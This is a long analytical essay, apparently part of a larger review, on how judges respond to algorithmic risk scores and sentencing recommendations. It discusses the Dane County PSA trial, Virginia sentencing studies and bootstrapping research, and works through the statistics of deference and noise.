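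The difference between the two groups is a better measure of deference. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate it at 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect is probably between 2 and 10 points. The judge disagreed with 30.1 percent of the recommendations in cases without the printout and 24.5 percent in cases with it, so the printout removed a little under a fifth of the disagreements. Lay participants in the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues reversed 23 percent of their predictions that conflicted with a program's advice. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since those participants had already committed to an answer, but they suggest that a professional judge was not much more resistant to advice than a layperson.

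These numbers are easy to mix up. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the PSA followed it 70 percent of the time, and the Harvard Gazette highlights that the judge rejected 30 percent of the recommendations. Both figures match the group in which the judge received no PSA printout and so had no recommendation to follow or reject.

The table also shows why the share of signature bonds hardly changed. With the printout, the judge imposed cash bail more often when the rule recommended it (52 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent without the printout) and less often when the rule recommended a signature bond (11 percent, compared with 15 percent). These two shifts nearly cancel out, as did the shifts for a poorer and a richer defendant in Skeem and colleagues' experiment.

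Even the 5.6 points could be too low, because the same judge decided both kinds of case. A judge who sees the PSA's short list of factors in every second case may learn the pattern and apply it to the others, which would make the two groups more alike. Ben-Michael and colleagues have to assume that this did not happen. They cite evidence that the printout in one case did not affect decisions in later ones, but slow learning over many months is hard to rule out.

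### Errors that nobody observes

To find out whether the PSA improved the judge's decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when the judge imposes cash bail on someone who would not have committed a new crime if released on a signature bond, and a false negative occurs when the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then commits one.

False negatives show up in arrest records, but false positives do not. Once the judge sets cash bail, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it affects every attempt to grade judges on their predictions. Random assignment provides a partial way around it. Imai and colleagues' slightly earlier version of the data shows how:

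| | No printout (943 cases) | Printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The first row contains the false negatives, which fell by 1.1 points. The last row contains the false positives, along with people who would have committed a crime. Because case numbers decided who went into which group, the share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, *s*, should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Some of these people are in the second row and the rest are the false positives, so the false positives are *s* − 52.4 percent in one group and *s* − 53.1 percent in the other. The unknown *s* cancels when the two are compared, so the false positives fell by 0.7 points.

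Together, the errors fell by a little under two points. A rough calculation puts the margin of error at about seven points either way, so the data are compatible with a moderate improvement, no change, or some harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined method on updated data and also found no significant change in either kind of error, overall or separately by race and sex.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial "reasonably powered" and take its result as a sign that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. The result is good evidence against a transformation, but the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. If the printout only ever moved the judge towards the recommendation, it changed about 5.6 percent of decisions. Even if every change had corrected a mistake, the improvement would have been smaller than the margin of error in the rough calculation above.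 A tool that changes so few decisions can't do much good or harm, and a trial of this size would struggle to detect either.

The results for the whole trial are consistent with this. Griffin, Danser and colleagues, in *Abbreviated Summary of Final Report*, found that decisions shifted modestly toward the recommendations, with no corresponding change in new crime. A county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), had already announced that, starting in January 2020, staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody. The council received the trial results four years later, according to Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024).

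### The rule was harsher than the judge

The trial had no group in which the PSA alone decided, but its data narrow the range of results such a group could have had. When the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge chose one, the outcome is on record. When the judge set cash bail instead, the outcome under a signature bond is unknown, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst possibilities for those cases.

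Even with this uncertainty, the rule alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, especially among non-white defendants. This is unsurprising, since the rule recommended cash bail for 36 percent of defendants and the judge imposed it on 25 percent. The difference in false negatives was generally not statistically significant.

James Greiner, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that the algorithm seemed to have been "set to be too harsh". He and Kosuke Imai argue that recalibrating it would fix the problem, and Imai adds that an algorithm is much easier to correct than a person. The harshness comes at least partly from the county's rule, and the county could change its cut-offs without changing the scores. The finding that the "AI" did worse than the judge therefore mainly reflects the cut-offs one county chose.

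Whether the judge or the rule does better also depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the judge's decisions were preferable if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed new crime. Below that ratio the data don't show which is better, and they don't favour the rule at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The working paper *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) also looked at violent crime alone. In that analysis, the judge's decisions were preferable even if an unnecessary cash bail is only about a third as bad as a missed violent crime.

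The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Like the PSA, it was harsher than the judge, with many more false positives. The comparison with the judge was hardly fair because the model did not have the police affidavit or hear the lawyers, though the PSA also lacked this information.

Finally, Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that a court should show a judge the PSA only when the defendant has a violence flag and fairly high scores for both missed court dates and new crime. This policy would reduce the error rate by just one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA, so the result is a weak argument for the tool.

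### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia has used risk scores for longer and with many more judges. In the early 2000s, the state added them to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies, to divert a large share of low-risk offenders from jail or prison, and for sex offences, to allow longer sentences for high-risk offenders. Judges kept the final say in both kinds of case.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019 working paper; revised version published in a journal in 2024) used two methods to estimate the effects. One compares defendants just on either side of a cut-off. Suppose the guidelines recommend diversion for anyone with up to 30 points. Defendants with 30 and 31 points are almost equally risky, but only those with 30 get the recommendation. If sentences jump between 30 and 31, the recommendation is the likely cause.

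Sentences changed sharply at the score cut-offs. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Sex offenders just above their cut-off, for whom the guidelines allowed a longer sentence, were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were 34 percent longer.

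Fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for diversion received it. As in Dane County, the compliance rate is a poor guide to how much the recommendations influenced judges. Near the cut-off, the recommendation changed the outcome for only about 6 in 100 people, so many of the people diverted there would probably have avoided jail without the recommendation.

The cut-off method can't show whether Virginia was better off with the tool than without it, so Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants eligible for a risk assessment with ineligible defendants, before and after the state introduced the tool. If sentences changed more for the eligible group, the tool is a plausible reason, assuming the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

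For nonviolent offenders, the tool had no net effect on incarceration or sentence length, and the estimates were precise. It did change sentences at the cut-off, so judges seem to have shifted jail and prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones.

That should have reduced crime. If a state moves 100 prison places from people with a 20 percent chance of reoffending to people with a 40 percent chance, it should expect 20 fewer people to reoffend while those places are full. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. They also found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time, which suggested to them that judges did not find the scores useful.

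### Why reoffending did not fall

In an earlier simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a machine-learning algorithm that decided who to release before trial reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent or, alternatively, incarceration by up to 41.9 percent. The simulated algorithm made the decisions itself, whereas the one in Virginia only advised the people who made them.

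Stevenson and Doleac think age explains much of why judges departed from the scores. Young people reoffend more, so nearly every risk tool gives youth a lot of weight. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because a 19-year-old is less to blame for a bad decision than a 40-year-old. When the tool gave young defendants high scores, judges often diverted them anyway.

The tool still led to harsher outcomes for young defendants. Their probability of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences became 12 percent longer. If judges had always followed the recommendations, these increases would have been about four times as large, at 15 points and 53 percent.

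A judge who sends a high-scoring teenager home may agree with the tool about the risk and still think that prison is the wrong punishment, so it would be wrong to count these overrides as mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies overestimated how often judges make prediction errors, because those studies treated every release of a high-risk defendant as a failure to see the risk.

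This is convincing for sentencing, where blame matters, but less so for the bail cases that Kleinberg and colleagues studied, where the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight or a new arrest. Those judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk. They were most likely to release a high-risk person if the current charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. Sympathy for the young can't explain all of that. The judges seem to have given too much weight to the most striking fact in front of them, although some may have thought it disproportionate to jail someone over a small offence.

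Stevenson and Doleac also tested whether prison makes high-risk people more likely to reoffend later, which would cancel out the benefit of locking them up. They found that incarceration instead reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

They also asked whether the tool predicted poorly. Even a better version they built explained less than 3 percent of the variation in who reoffended. A tool like that can still sort people into groups with different average risks, as Virginia's did, but experienced judges may learn little from it that they hadn't already worked out from the criminal record.

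Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened the gap between black and white defendants statewide, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for black defendants. In the courts where judges responded most to the tool, the gap did widen. Black defendants had higher scores, and judges were also more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores, which resembles selective adherence.

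### When an override helps

Overrides in Virginia show that judges depart from the advice, but not whether they do better as a result. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tried to answer that question for 62 judges, using the random assignment of cases and machine-learning models that predict each judge's own decisions.

Random assignment helps because it gives judges similar mixes of defendants. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants and release 80. Of those released, 12 of the first judge's defendants miss court or commit a crime, compared with 20 of the second's. If their caseloads are alike, the first judge is better at choosing whom to detain, unless the difference is due to luck. Researchers can compare an algorithm with a judge in the same way, by estimating how many failures there would have been if the algorithm had chosen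 which 80 to release. The selective labels problem applies here too, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judge detained. But a more lenient judge will have released similar people, whose behaviour suggests what the detained people would have done.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Angelova and her co-authors found that some judges did better than the algorithmic recommendations. To find out why, the researchers collected more facts from the case reports, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's advice. A model that included these facts was better at predicting the decisions of the successful judges, but worse at predicting those of the unsuccessful ones.

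The successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which doesn't predict misconduct particularly well. This is an easy mistake to make, because a judge might reasonably worry that someone from another state will go home and never return.

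In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's terms, both kinds of judge look beyond the recorded facts, but the successful ones pick up useful information (*U*) while the others pick up mostly noise (*ε*). Discouraging overrides would therefore waste the first group's knowledge, and encouraging them would give the second group more room for error. The lists of good and bad cues are tentative because the study covered only 62 judges, but they suggest that a court could learn from its own overrides if it recorded the reasons for them and later checked the outcomes.

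In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared how often the judge correctly overrode the tool's recommendation in cases with and without the printout. They found no clear difference, so knowing what the tool advised did not seem to help the judge spot its mistakes.

### Persuasion or protection

A recommendation can change a ruling without changing what the judge believes about the defendant. Many judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who commits another crime does a judge more damage than jailing someone who wouldn't have. A low risk score offers some protection, because the judge can point to it if the defendant reoffends. Stevenson and Doleac call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender who featured in American political attack ads in the 1980s.

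After Virginia introduced a risk assessment tool for sex offences, incarceration rates and sentence lengths for sex offenders fell overall, even though the tool could only raise the maximum recommended sentence, and only for people with high scores. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges may have already wanted to be lenient to some of these offenders and felt safer doing so once there was a low score in the file, though they did not test this directly. This seems more likely than the tool persuading judges that most of these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, because it only ranks offenders and gives no probability of reoffending.

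The jumps at the cut-offs are also difficult to explain by information alone. One extra point reflects almost no difference in risk, so a judge who used the score purely as information should treat people just above and just below a cut-off almost identically. Yet their chances of incarceration differed by 6 percentage points. A judge who wants protection has a good reason to care about the cut-off, because the official recommendation changes there. So does a judge who reads the recommendation and ignores the points, though that would be a careless way to use the tool.

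Kentucky introduced a pretrial risk tool as part of a bail reform, in the hope that judges would release more people. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to such tools, summarises research that found no overall increase in releases and a wider racial gap. Judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for black defendants than for similar white defendants.

A low score could have protected judges from blame without affecting both decisions equally, because protection is useful only to a judge who wants to release the defendant in the first place. Judges who were already inclined to release white defendants could have used the score to justify doing so, and set it aside when they had no such inclination. They may also have expected more public anger if a black defendant reoffended, in which case the same score would have protected them less. A score that simply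 informed judges should have had the same effect for both defendants, but persuasion could still produce the difference if judges found low scores more believable for white defendants. The research on Kentucky does not establish which of these happened.

If scores work by informing judges, a more accurate tool should lead to better rulings. If they work by protecting judges from blame, a worthless tool with official approval could change as many decisions as an accurate one. A county that wants more releases might welcome that, but it could get the same effect from a written policy stating when release is the default.

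### What 22 weaker studies add

Most courts that adopt a risk tool never run a trial or a study as careful as the Virginia one. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 observational studies of courts and agencies that started using risk tools. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Viljoen's team found lower rates of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and reoffending (odds ratio 0.85).

The reduction in reoffending is small, but the reduction in jailing is not, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call both small. If 30 percent of people reoffended before, an odds ratio of 0.85 would lower that to about 27 percent. If 40 percent of defendants went to jail before, an odds ratio of 0.63 would lower that to about 30 percent, so about a quarter fewer defendants would go to jail.

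The tools may not have caused this change. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rate the strength of the evidence as low. A county rarely introduces a risk tool by itself. It may also hire pretrial staff, send text reminders about court dates or elect a prosecutor who asks for bail less often, and a simple comparison of the years before and after can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of these other changes. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac used ineligible defendants as a comparison group and found no effect on incarceration for nonviolent offences. The Dane County trial also found almost no change in the overall use of cash bail. These two studies can't prove that the average of the 22 others is wrong, but they give good reason to doubt it because their designs are much better.

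The evidence on racial gaps has similar problems. Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent (2024) reviewed 21 articles and found little sign that risk tools widen racial or ethnic disparities, but they also noted a lack of high-quality studies. An average over many places could easily hide results like those in Kentucky and in the most responsive courts in Virginia.

### Do judges rely too much on scores?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most, very modest" effects on courts, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They argue that the frequent overrides and the declining use in Virginia should calm fears of automation bias.

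The first conclusion is well supported for overall rates of detention and crime, at least for the few tools that researchers have studied properly. It is less true for individuals. In Virginia, a single point could make a sentence 23 percent shorter, a large effect for that defendant even if someone else's longer sentence offsets it in the state's statistics.

The second conclusion is shakier, because over-reliance means following advice when it is wrong, and a high override rate doesn't measure that. A judge might reject 30 of 100 recommendations, all 30 of them sound, and accept the other 70, of which 20 are wrong. She overrides the tool often but follows it every time it is wrong. To detect this, researchers need to know which recommendations were wrong, and the selective labels problem usually prevents that.

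Software faults can help get around this because they produce scores that are wrong for reasons unrelated to the case. One such fault occurred in child-welfare screening, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff often overrode the incorrect scores. This encouraging result supports Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's side of the argument better than any courtroom evidence does.

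The nearest equivalent in a court is Bushway, Owens and Piehl's study of Maryland's sentencing worksheets. By contrast, arithmetic errors in drug cases there partly carried over into the sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite the study as evidence of anchoring, but it is also evidence that judges follow wrong advice. The worksheets apply sentencing guidelines and do not predict reoffending, so judges may have felt more obliged to follow them than they would a risk score. The mistakes may also have been harder to notice. A screener who has read an alarming report can see that a very low score makes no sense, but a recommendation that is ten months too long looks normal.

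The Dane County trial contains a hint of the same problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the county's rule recommended cash bail too often, and that the printout made the judge more likely to impose cash bail when the rule recommended it. Some of the extra cash bail probably went to people who would have stayed out of trouble. The printout also prevented cash bail in some other cases, and the total number of errors did not measurably change. This could mean that the judge ignored the tool, or that the tool caused about as many mistakes as it prevented. The first explanation is unlikely because the judge agreed with the rule more often when given the printout.

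None of these court studies looked for errors of omission. If a judge sees no violence flag and skims the police report, the data won't reveal it, because court records include the ruling but not how carefully the judge read the file. The declining use of scores in Virginia is reassuring, since judges who have stopped using a tool are unlikely to become less careful because of it. But that decline is an average from one state with a fairly old tool, and Stevenson and Doleac found that the recommendations influenced judges much more in some courts than in others.

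## Whether a shared recommendation makes rulings more consistent

The Dane County trial can't show whether a recommendation makes different judges decide more alike, because its published analyses cover only one judge. The main reason to expect this effect is much older psychology research, in which formulas that imitated experts often predicted better than the experts did.

### Formulas that beat the people they imitate

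A regression on a judge's past sentences can copy her habits without data on how any of her cases turned out, a procedure psychologists call bootstrapping. It finds the weights that best reproduce her sentences, perhaps eight months for each prior conviction and another ten if there was a weapon. The formula then always adds eight months per conviction, even though the judge may add five one day and eleven the next.

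In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested whether a formula that imitates a person's judgments predicts better than the person. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had read the personality-test results of 861 psychiatric patients and had rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, using the test's 11 scales, and compared the ratings and the formulas' predictions with the patients' actual diagnoses. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas. According to *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979), 26 of the 29 formulas predicted better than the psychologist they imitated.

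The formulas' advantage is small because they removed some of the psychologists' insight along with their random error. The formulas reproduced the psychologists' ratings with an average correlation of 0.77. If everything else in the ratings had been random error, the psychologists would have scored only 0.24, which is the formulas' score of 0.31 multiplied by 0.77. They scored 0.28, so their departures from their own formulas contained some insight, worth about 0.04. The formulas gained 0.07 from consistency and lost that 0.04, for a net advantage of 0.03.

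Goldberg also averaged the 29 ratings for each patient, which is another way to remove noise. The averaged ratings scored 0.35, and a formula fitted to them scored 0.33. A formula no longer helped once averaging had removed most of the inconsistency, which is good evidence that its advantage came from consistency. Courts can seldom use averaging because most defendants have only one judge.

Later studies mostly support Goldberg's finding. Dawes describes one in which psychology students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades, and every formula was more accurate than the person it imitated. The one published exception he knew of was a study by Libby in which 43 loan officers predicted bankruptcies. The officers were right 74 percent of the time, and their formulas were right 72 percent of the time. When Goldberg corrected for some very skewed financial ratios and reanalysed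 the data, 72 percent of the formulas were more accurate than the officers they imitated.

Even formulas with random weights can beat experts, so distilling an expert's wisdom may not be what makes these formulas work. Dawes (1972) found this in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, provided each fact was coded to count in the right direction. In his later article, he gave equal weight to graduate students' test scores, their grades and the selectivity of their college to predict how faculty would rate them. These predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee, although the committee's figure is based on only 23 students. If the facts are well chosen, using them the same way every time seems to matter more than finding the perfect weights.

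A consistent formula can still be inaccurate, because bootstrapping removes the errors that vary from one occasion to the next but keeps those the expert makes every time. In Goldberg's study, the least accurate psychologist scored 0.14 and the least accurate formula scored 0.16.

### Predicting the judges instead of the defendants

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied the same idea to bail, using data on 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained one machine-learning model to predict which defendants would miss court and another, the "predicted judge", to predict which ones judges would release. The predicted judge had no information about what defendants did after release. It ranked defendants by how likely a judge was to release them, and the researchers simulated releasing people in that order.

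The predicted judge did much better than the real judges. This is more surprising than Goldberg's finding, because his psychologists saw only test results, whereas the New York judges saw the defendants and heard the lawyers. The judges therefore had what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call *U*, the relevant facts missing from the record, and the model did not. If the judges had used *U* well, replacing them with a model of their own decisions should have made the results worse. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern was mostly noise.

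The result doesn't show which kind of noise was responsible. A model fitted to many judges' decisions averages out their lasting differences as well as their changing moods, so its success isn't evidence that mood or fatigue matters much. The result is also an average over a whole city. Angelova and her co-authors found that some judges did better than an algorithm because they picked up useful facts that it lacked.

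The study's better-known results come from the model that predicted missed court dates. The judges released 73.6 percent of defendants, and 11.3 percent of all defendants missed court. In the simulation, releasing the same number of people in order of predicted risk cut missed court dates by 24.7 percent, to about 8.5 percent of all defendants. Alternatively, using the predictions to release more people reduced the share of defendants in jail from 26.4 to 15.4 percent while keeping missed court dates at the judges' level.

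These gains are simulated. To get around the selective labels problem, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that defendants in jail would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. But if judges never release young men with a certain gang tattoo, and the tattoo predicts trouble, then the young men they do release will behave better than the ones in jail would have.

The researchers checked their assumption in two ways. First, they assumed the worst, that everyone detained by the most lenient fifth of judges would have missed court. The estimated reduction in missed court dates shrank from 24.7 percent to about 14 percent, and the reduction in jailing shrank by a little more than half. Second, they compared lenient judges with stricter ones. Cases were assigned largely according to which judge was working that day, so different judges saw similar defendants. The second most lenient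 fifth of judges jailed more people than the most lenient fifth. They could have reached their higher jailing rate by detaining everyone in the riskiest 12 percent, but only a third of their extra detentions came from that group.

The second check is more convincing because it concerns people whom the most lenient judges released, so their behaviour is on record. It also bears on consistency, because it shows that the judges disagreed about who was risky. If they had differed only in how much risk they would tolerate, a strict judge would have jailed everyone a lenient judge jailed, plus the next riskiest people.

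Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2022 working paper, published in a journal in 2024) reached a more cautious conclusion from the same city's data. He points out that pooling judges assumes they all have the same priorities and private information, so he examined each judge separately and looked for decisions that no reasonable set of priorities could explain. Suppose a judge releases a group of defendants of whom 50 percent miss court and detains another group of whom at most 30 percent would have. If the groups differ only in facts that should matter for risk, such as previous missed hearings, the judge has ranked them wrongly, however lenient or strict she is.

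At least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes of this kind, and the other 80 percent did not necessarily predict well. The mistakes occurred mainly with the defendants with the highest and lowest risk, whom judges treated too much alike. Letting an algorithm make only those decisions did at least as well as the judges on Rambachan's measure of welfare, which combines missed court dates with detention, and improved the worst-case result by up to 20 percent. Letting it make every decision could reduce welfare by up to 25 percent or improve it, depending on how bad one considers a missed court date compared with a detention.

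The mistakes that Rambachan found are a form of bias, because the judge makes them repeatedly. A model that imitated such a judge would consistently make the same mistakes. A model that predicts defendants' behaviour could correct them, but only if the judge follows it. In both simulations, however, the algorithm makes the decisions.

### How much a shared recommendation can reduce noise

When a judge keeps the decision, a recommendation usually moves her only part of the way. If *w* is the weight she gives it, then:

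final sentence = (1 − *w*) × her own sentence + *w* × recommendation

Suppose one judge would give a burglar 20 months and another would give him 40. Both see a recommendation of 30 months and give it a weight of 0.3. The first judge moves up to 23 months and the second moves down to 37, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 months to 14. It shrinks because the recommendation is the same for both judges, and the sentences they would have given on their own now count for only 70 percent of the result.

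The same is true of a whole court. If the judges' sentences for one case have a standard deviation of 10 months, giving the recommendation a weight of 0.3 reduces it to 7. In general, a weight of *w* multiplies the standard deviation by 1 − *w*. The reduction doesn't depend on whether the recommendation is any good, so a recommendation of 30 months and one of 300 would both leave a standard deviation of 7.

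An error in the recommendation therefore becomes an error that every judge shares. If the recommendation is *b* months too long, all the sentences become *w* × *b* months longer than they should be. For judges who would otherwise be right on average, the mean squared error is:

mean squared error = (1 − *w*)² × noise² + *w*² × *b*²

Without the tool, the error in this court is 10², or 100. With a weight of 0.3, it is 49 + 0.09 × *b*². That is more than 100 once *b* is above about 24 months. The break-even point depends on how much weight the judges give the tool:

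| Weight on the recommendation | Noise with the tool | Size of error at which the tool does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 months | 44 months |
| 0.3 | 7 months | 24 months |
| 0.6 | 4 months | 15 months |
| 1 | 0 months | 10 months |

If judges give a recommendation little weight, it has to be very wrong to do harm on average. With a weight of 0.6, close to the influence that Green and Chen measured in their lay participants, a much smaller error is enough to do harm on average.

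The calculation assumes that the judges are right on average, which is optimistic. If they all tend to be eight months too harsh, a recommendation based on their past sentences will probably be too harsh by the same amount. Sentences would then become more alike but stay eight months too long. A recommendation that errs in the opposite direction from the judges could make the average sentence more accurate. Measuring how much judges agree can't distinguish between these cases.

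For yes-or-no decisions, *w* can stand for the share of disagreements in which the judge gives way to the recommendation. In Dane County, the printout removed a little under a fifth of the disagreements. If every judge responded as the Dane County judge did, differences between judges' release rates would shrink by the same proportion. In the large city that Shroff and Vamvourellis studied, the standard deviation of those rates would fall from almost 10 percentage points to about 8. That would be a real improvement, but a defendant's chance of release would still depend heavily on which judge was working that day.

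### When judges use the same recommendation differently

Judges don't all give a recommendation the same weight, which brings back some of the variation. Two judges might both have given a defendant 30 months without the tool. If the tool recommends 50, the one who gives the recommendation a weight of 0.1 imposes 32 months and the one who gives it a weight of 0.5 imposes 40, so the tool has created an eight-month gap between them.

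Suppose half the judges in the court ignore the tool and the other half give it a weight of 0.6, so the average weight is still 0.3. If the recommendation matches the court's average sentence, the noise falls to 7.6 months, slightly more than the 7 months with equal weights. But the noise grows as the recommendation moves away from that average. The noise returns to the original 10 months when the recommendation is about 22 months from the average, and beyond that the judges disagree more than they did without the tool.

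How much weight a judge gives a recommendation may also depend on whether she likes it. Suppose a harsh judge plans to give a defendant 40 months and a lenient one plans to give 20. If the tool recommends 50, the harsh judge may take it as confirmation and move to 45, while the lenient judge dismisses it and stays at 20. The gap between them would widen from 20 months to 25, even though neither judge moved away from the recommendation. This would be selective adherence between judges, and researchers who measured only average agreement with the tool would count it as a success.

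Stevenson and Doleac found that some courts in Virginia responded to the recommendations much more than others, so two defendants with the same low score could benefit from it to quite different degrees.

A single judge may also weigh the same recommendation differently for different groups. In the Dane County data, Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the printout made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, although the PSA does not use a defendant's sex. Without the printout, 79 percent of women and 74 percent of men received a signature bond. With it, the figures were 84 and 72 percent, so the gap grew from about 5 points to 12. A rough calculation puts the margin of error for that change at about nine points, so the change could easily be due to chance.

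The recommendation can also vary, as it did when Maryland's sentencing worksheets contained arithmetic errors. If such errors had a standard deviation of 10 months, judges who gave the recommendation a weight of 0.3 would have noise of 7.6 months instead of 7. Software prevents addition errors, but the inputs can still differ, for example if some counties count a guilty plea as a conviction before sentencing and others don't.

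### What happened under bail and sentencing guidelines

Testing whether a recommendation makes judges rule more alike requires comparing several judges who receive it with several who don't. In a 1981 Philadelphia experiment described by Kleinberg and colleagues, John Goldkamp and Michael Gottfredson enrolled 16 judges and randomly chose half to receive bail guidelines based on statistical predictions of how likely defendants were to fail on release. The judges handled 1,920 cases in total.

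The judges who received the guidelines made decisions that matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges did. They released more of the lowest-risk defendants and fewer of the highest-risk ones.

(Imai and colleagues describe the Dane County trial as the first real-world randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores on judges' decisions, and cite Philadelphia as an earlier trial of bail guidelines. Since the Philadelphia guidelines also came from a statistical prediction, the distinction is a fine one.)

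Judges might follow the guidelines because doing so protects them from blame, or because a supervisor expects it. Their compliance in the experiment therefore doesn't quite show that they could have made better decisions before, although Kleinberg and colleagues argue that they would otherwise have ignored the guidelines. The judges' reasons matter less for consistency. If eight judges all move towards the same guidelines by similar amounts, their decisions should become more alike.

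A higher rate of agreement is only indirect evidence that rulings are more consistent. The direct measure would compare the spread of decisions among the eight judges with guidelines with the spread among the eight without. But with groups this small, one group's standard deviation would have to be more than twice the other's for the difference to be statistically significant on a standard test. A fall in standard deviation from 10 to 7, the result of a weight of 0.3, would probably go undetected. The number of cases doesn't help, because the question is about differences between judges, and there were only 16.

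The federal Sentencing Guidelines affected many more judges, but judges were not randomly assigned to use them. Anderson, Kling and Stith found that the gap between two typical judges' sentences shrank by about a fifth when measured in months, and by about a third when measured as a percentage of the average sentence. If the guidelines had worked exactly like the recommendation in the formula above, judges would have given them a weight of about 0.2 by the first measure and 0.35 by the second. Neither weight is large, given that the guidelines were binding at the time.

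The two measures also imply that the average sentence rose from about 29 months to about 35. The guidelines may not have caused all of that increase, since the mix of crimes and other laws could also have changed. Still, a smaller gap between judges is not enough to call a reform successful. If federal sentences were too short in 1986, longer ones were an improvement, but if they were about right, judges became more consistent and less correct.

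A comparison of judges' average sentences would also miss any variation that the guidelines shifted to an earlier stage. If two dealers did the same thing but a prosecutor charges one with a more serious offence, the guidelines prescribe different sentences for them, and judges who follow the guidelines consistently can still punish the two unequally.

The federal guidelines have been advisory since 2005, when the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker*. Judges must consider them but can depart from them. This makes the guidelines much more like a risk tool's recommendation than they were when Anderson and his co-authors studied them, so the earlier results probably overstate what an advisory tool might achieve. If judges give advisory guidelines less weight than binding ones, the formula predicts that some of the old differences between judges will return.

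### Do tired judges lean on recommendations?

A recommendation could also make one judge's rulings more consistent over a day. Because it doesn't vary with the time of day, a judge who gives it some weight should be less affected by her own fatigue. If fatigue would add four months to her sentences at the end of a session without the tool, giving the recommendation a constant weight of 0.3 would reduce that to 2.8 months. But fatigue might also increase the weight she gives it, since following advice is easier than thinking through a case.

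The closest evidence from courts concerns prosecutors' recommendations. In *Tired Judges?*, Torres and Williams (2022) analysed 284 bail hearings observed in two New Jersey jurisdictions before the state reformed its bail system. They measured fatigue by a case's place in the order and the length of the session. One of the two judges engaged less with defendants as fatigue increased, and fatigue affected the bail amounts both judges set. But Torres and Williams found no evidence that fatigue changed how far the judges departed from prosecutors' recommendations.

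The study covered so few hearings that it could have missed a substantial change. A simple comparison of how often judges agreed with prosecutors in the first and second halves of the sample would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Bail amounts also changed while departures from prosecutors' recommendations did not, which is slightly odd. The study may have been too small to detect a change in departures, or prosecutors' requests may have changed over the session too, since prosecutors sit through the same hearings and may get just as tired.

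Shroff and Vamvourellis found the same in a far larger sample. When prosecutors asked for unconditional release, judges agreed 99 percent of the time, so there was almost no room for fatigue to increase agreement. When prosecutors asked for bail, judges set it 57 percent of the time. If tired judges went along with the prosecutor, they should have set bail in more of these cases as the morning went on and in fewer after lunch.

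Agreement was 2.7 points lower in the half hour after lunch than in the half hour before, as one would expect if tired judges defer more. But the difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers compared the 45 minutes before and after lunch. Judges may defer slightly more before lunch, but a large effect is unlikely.

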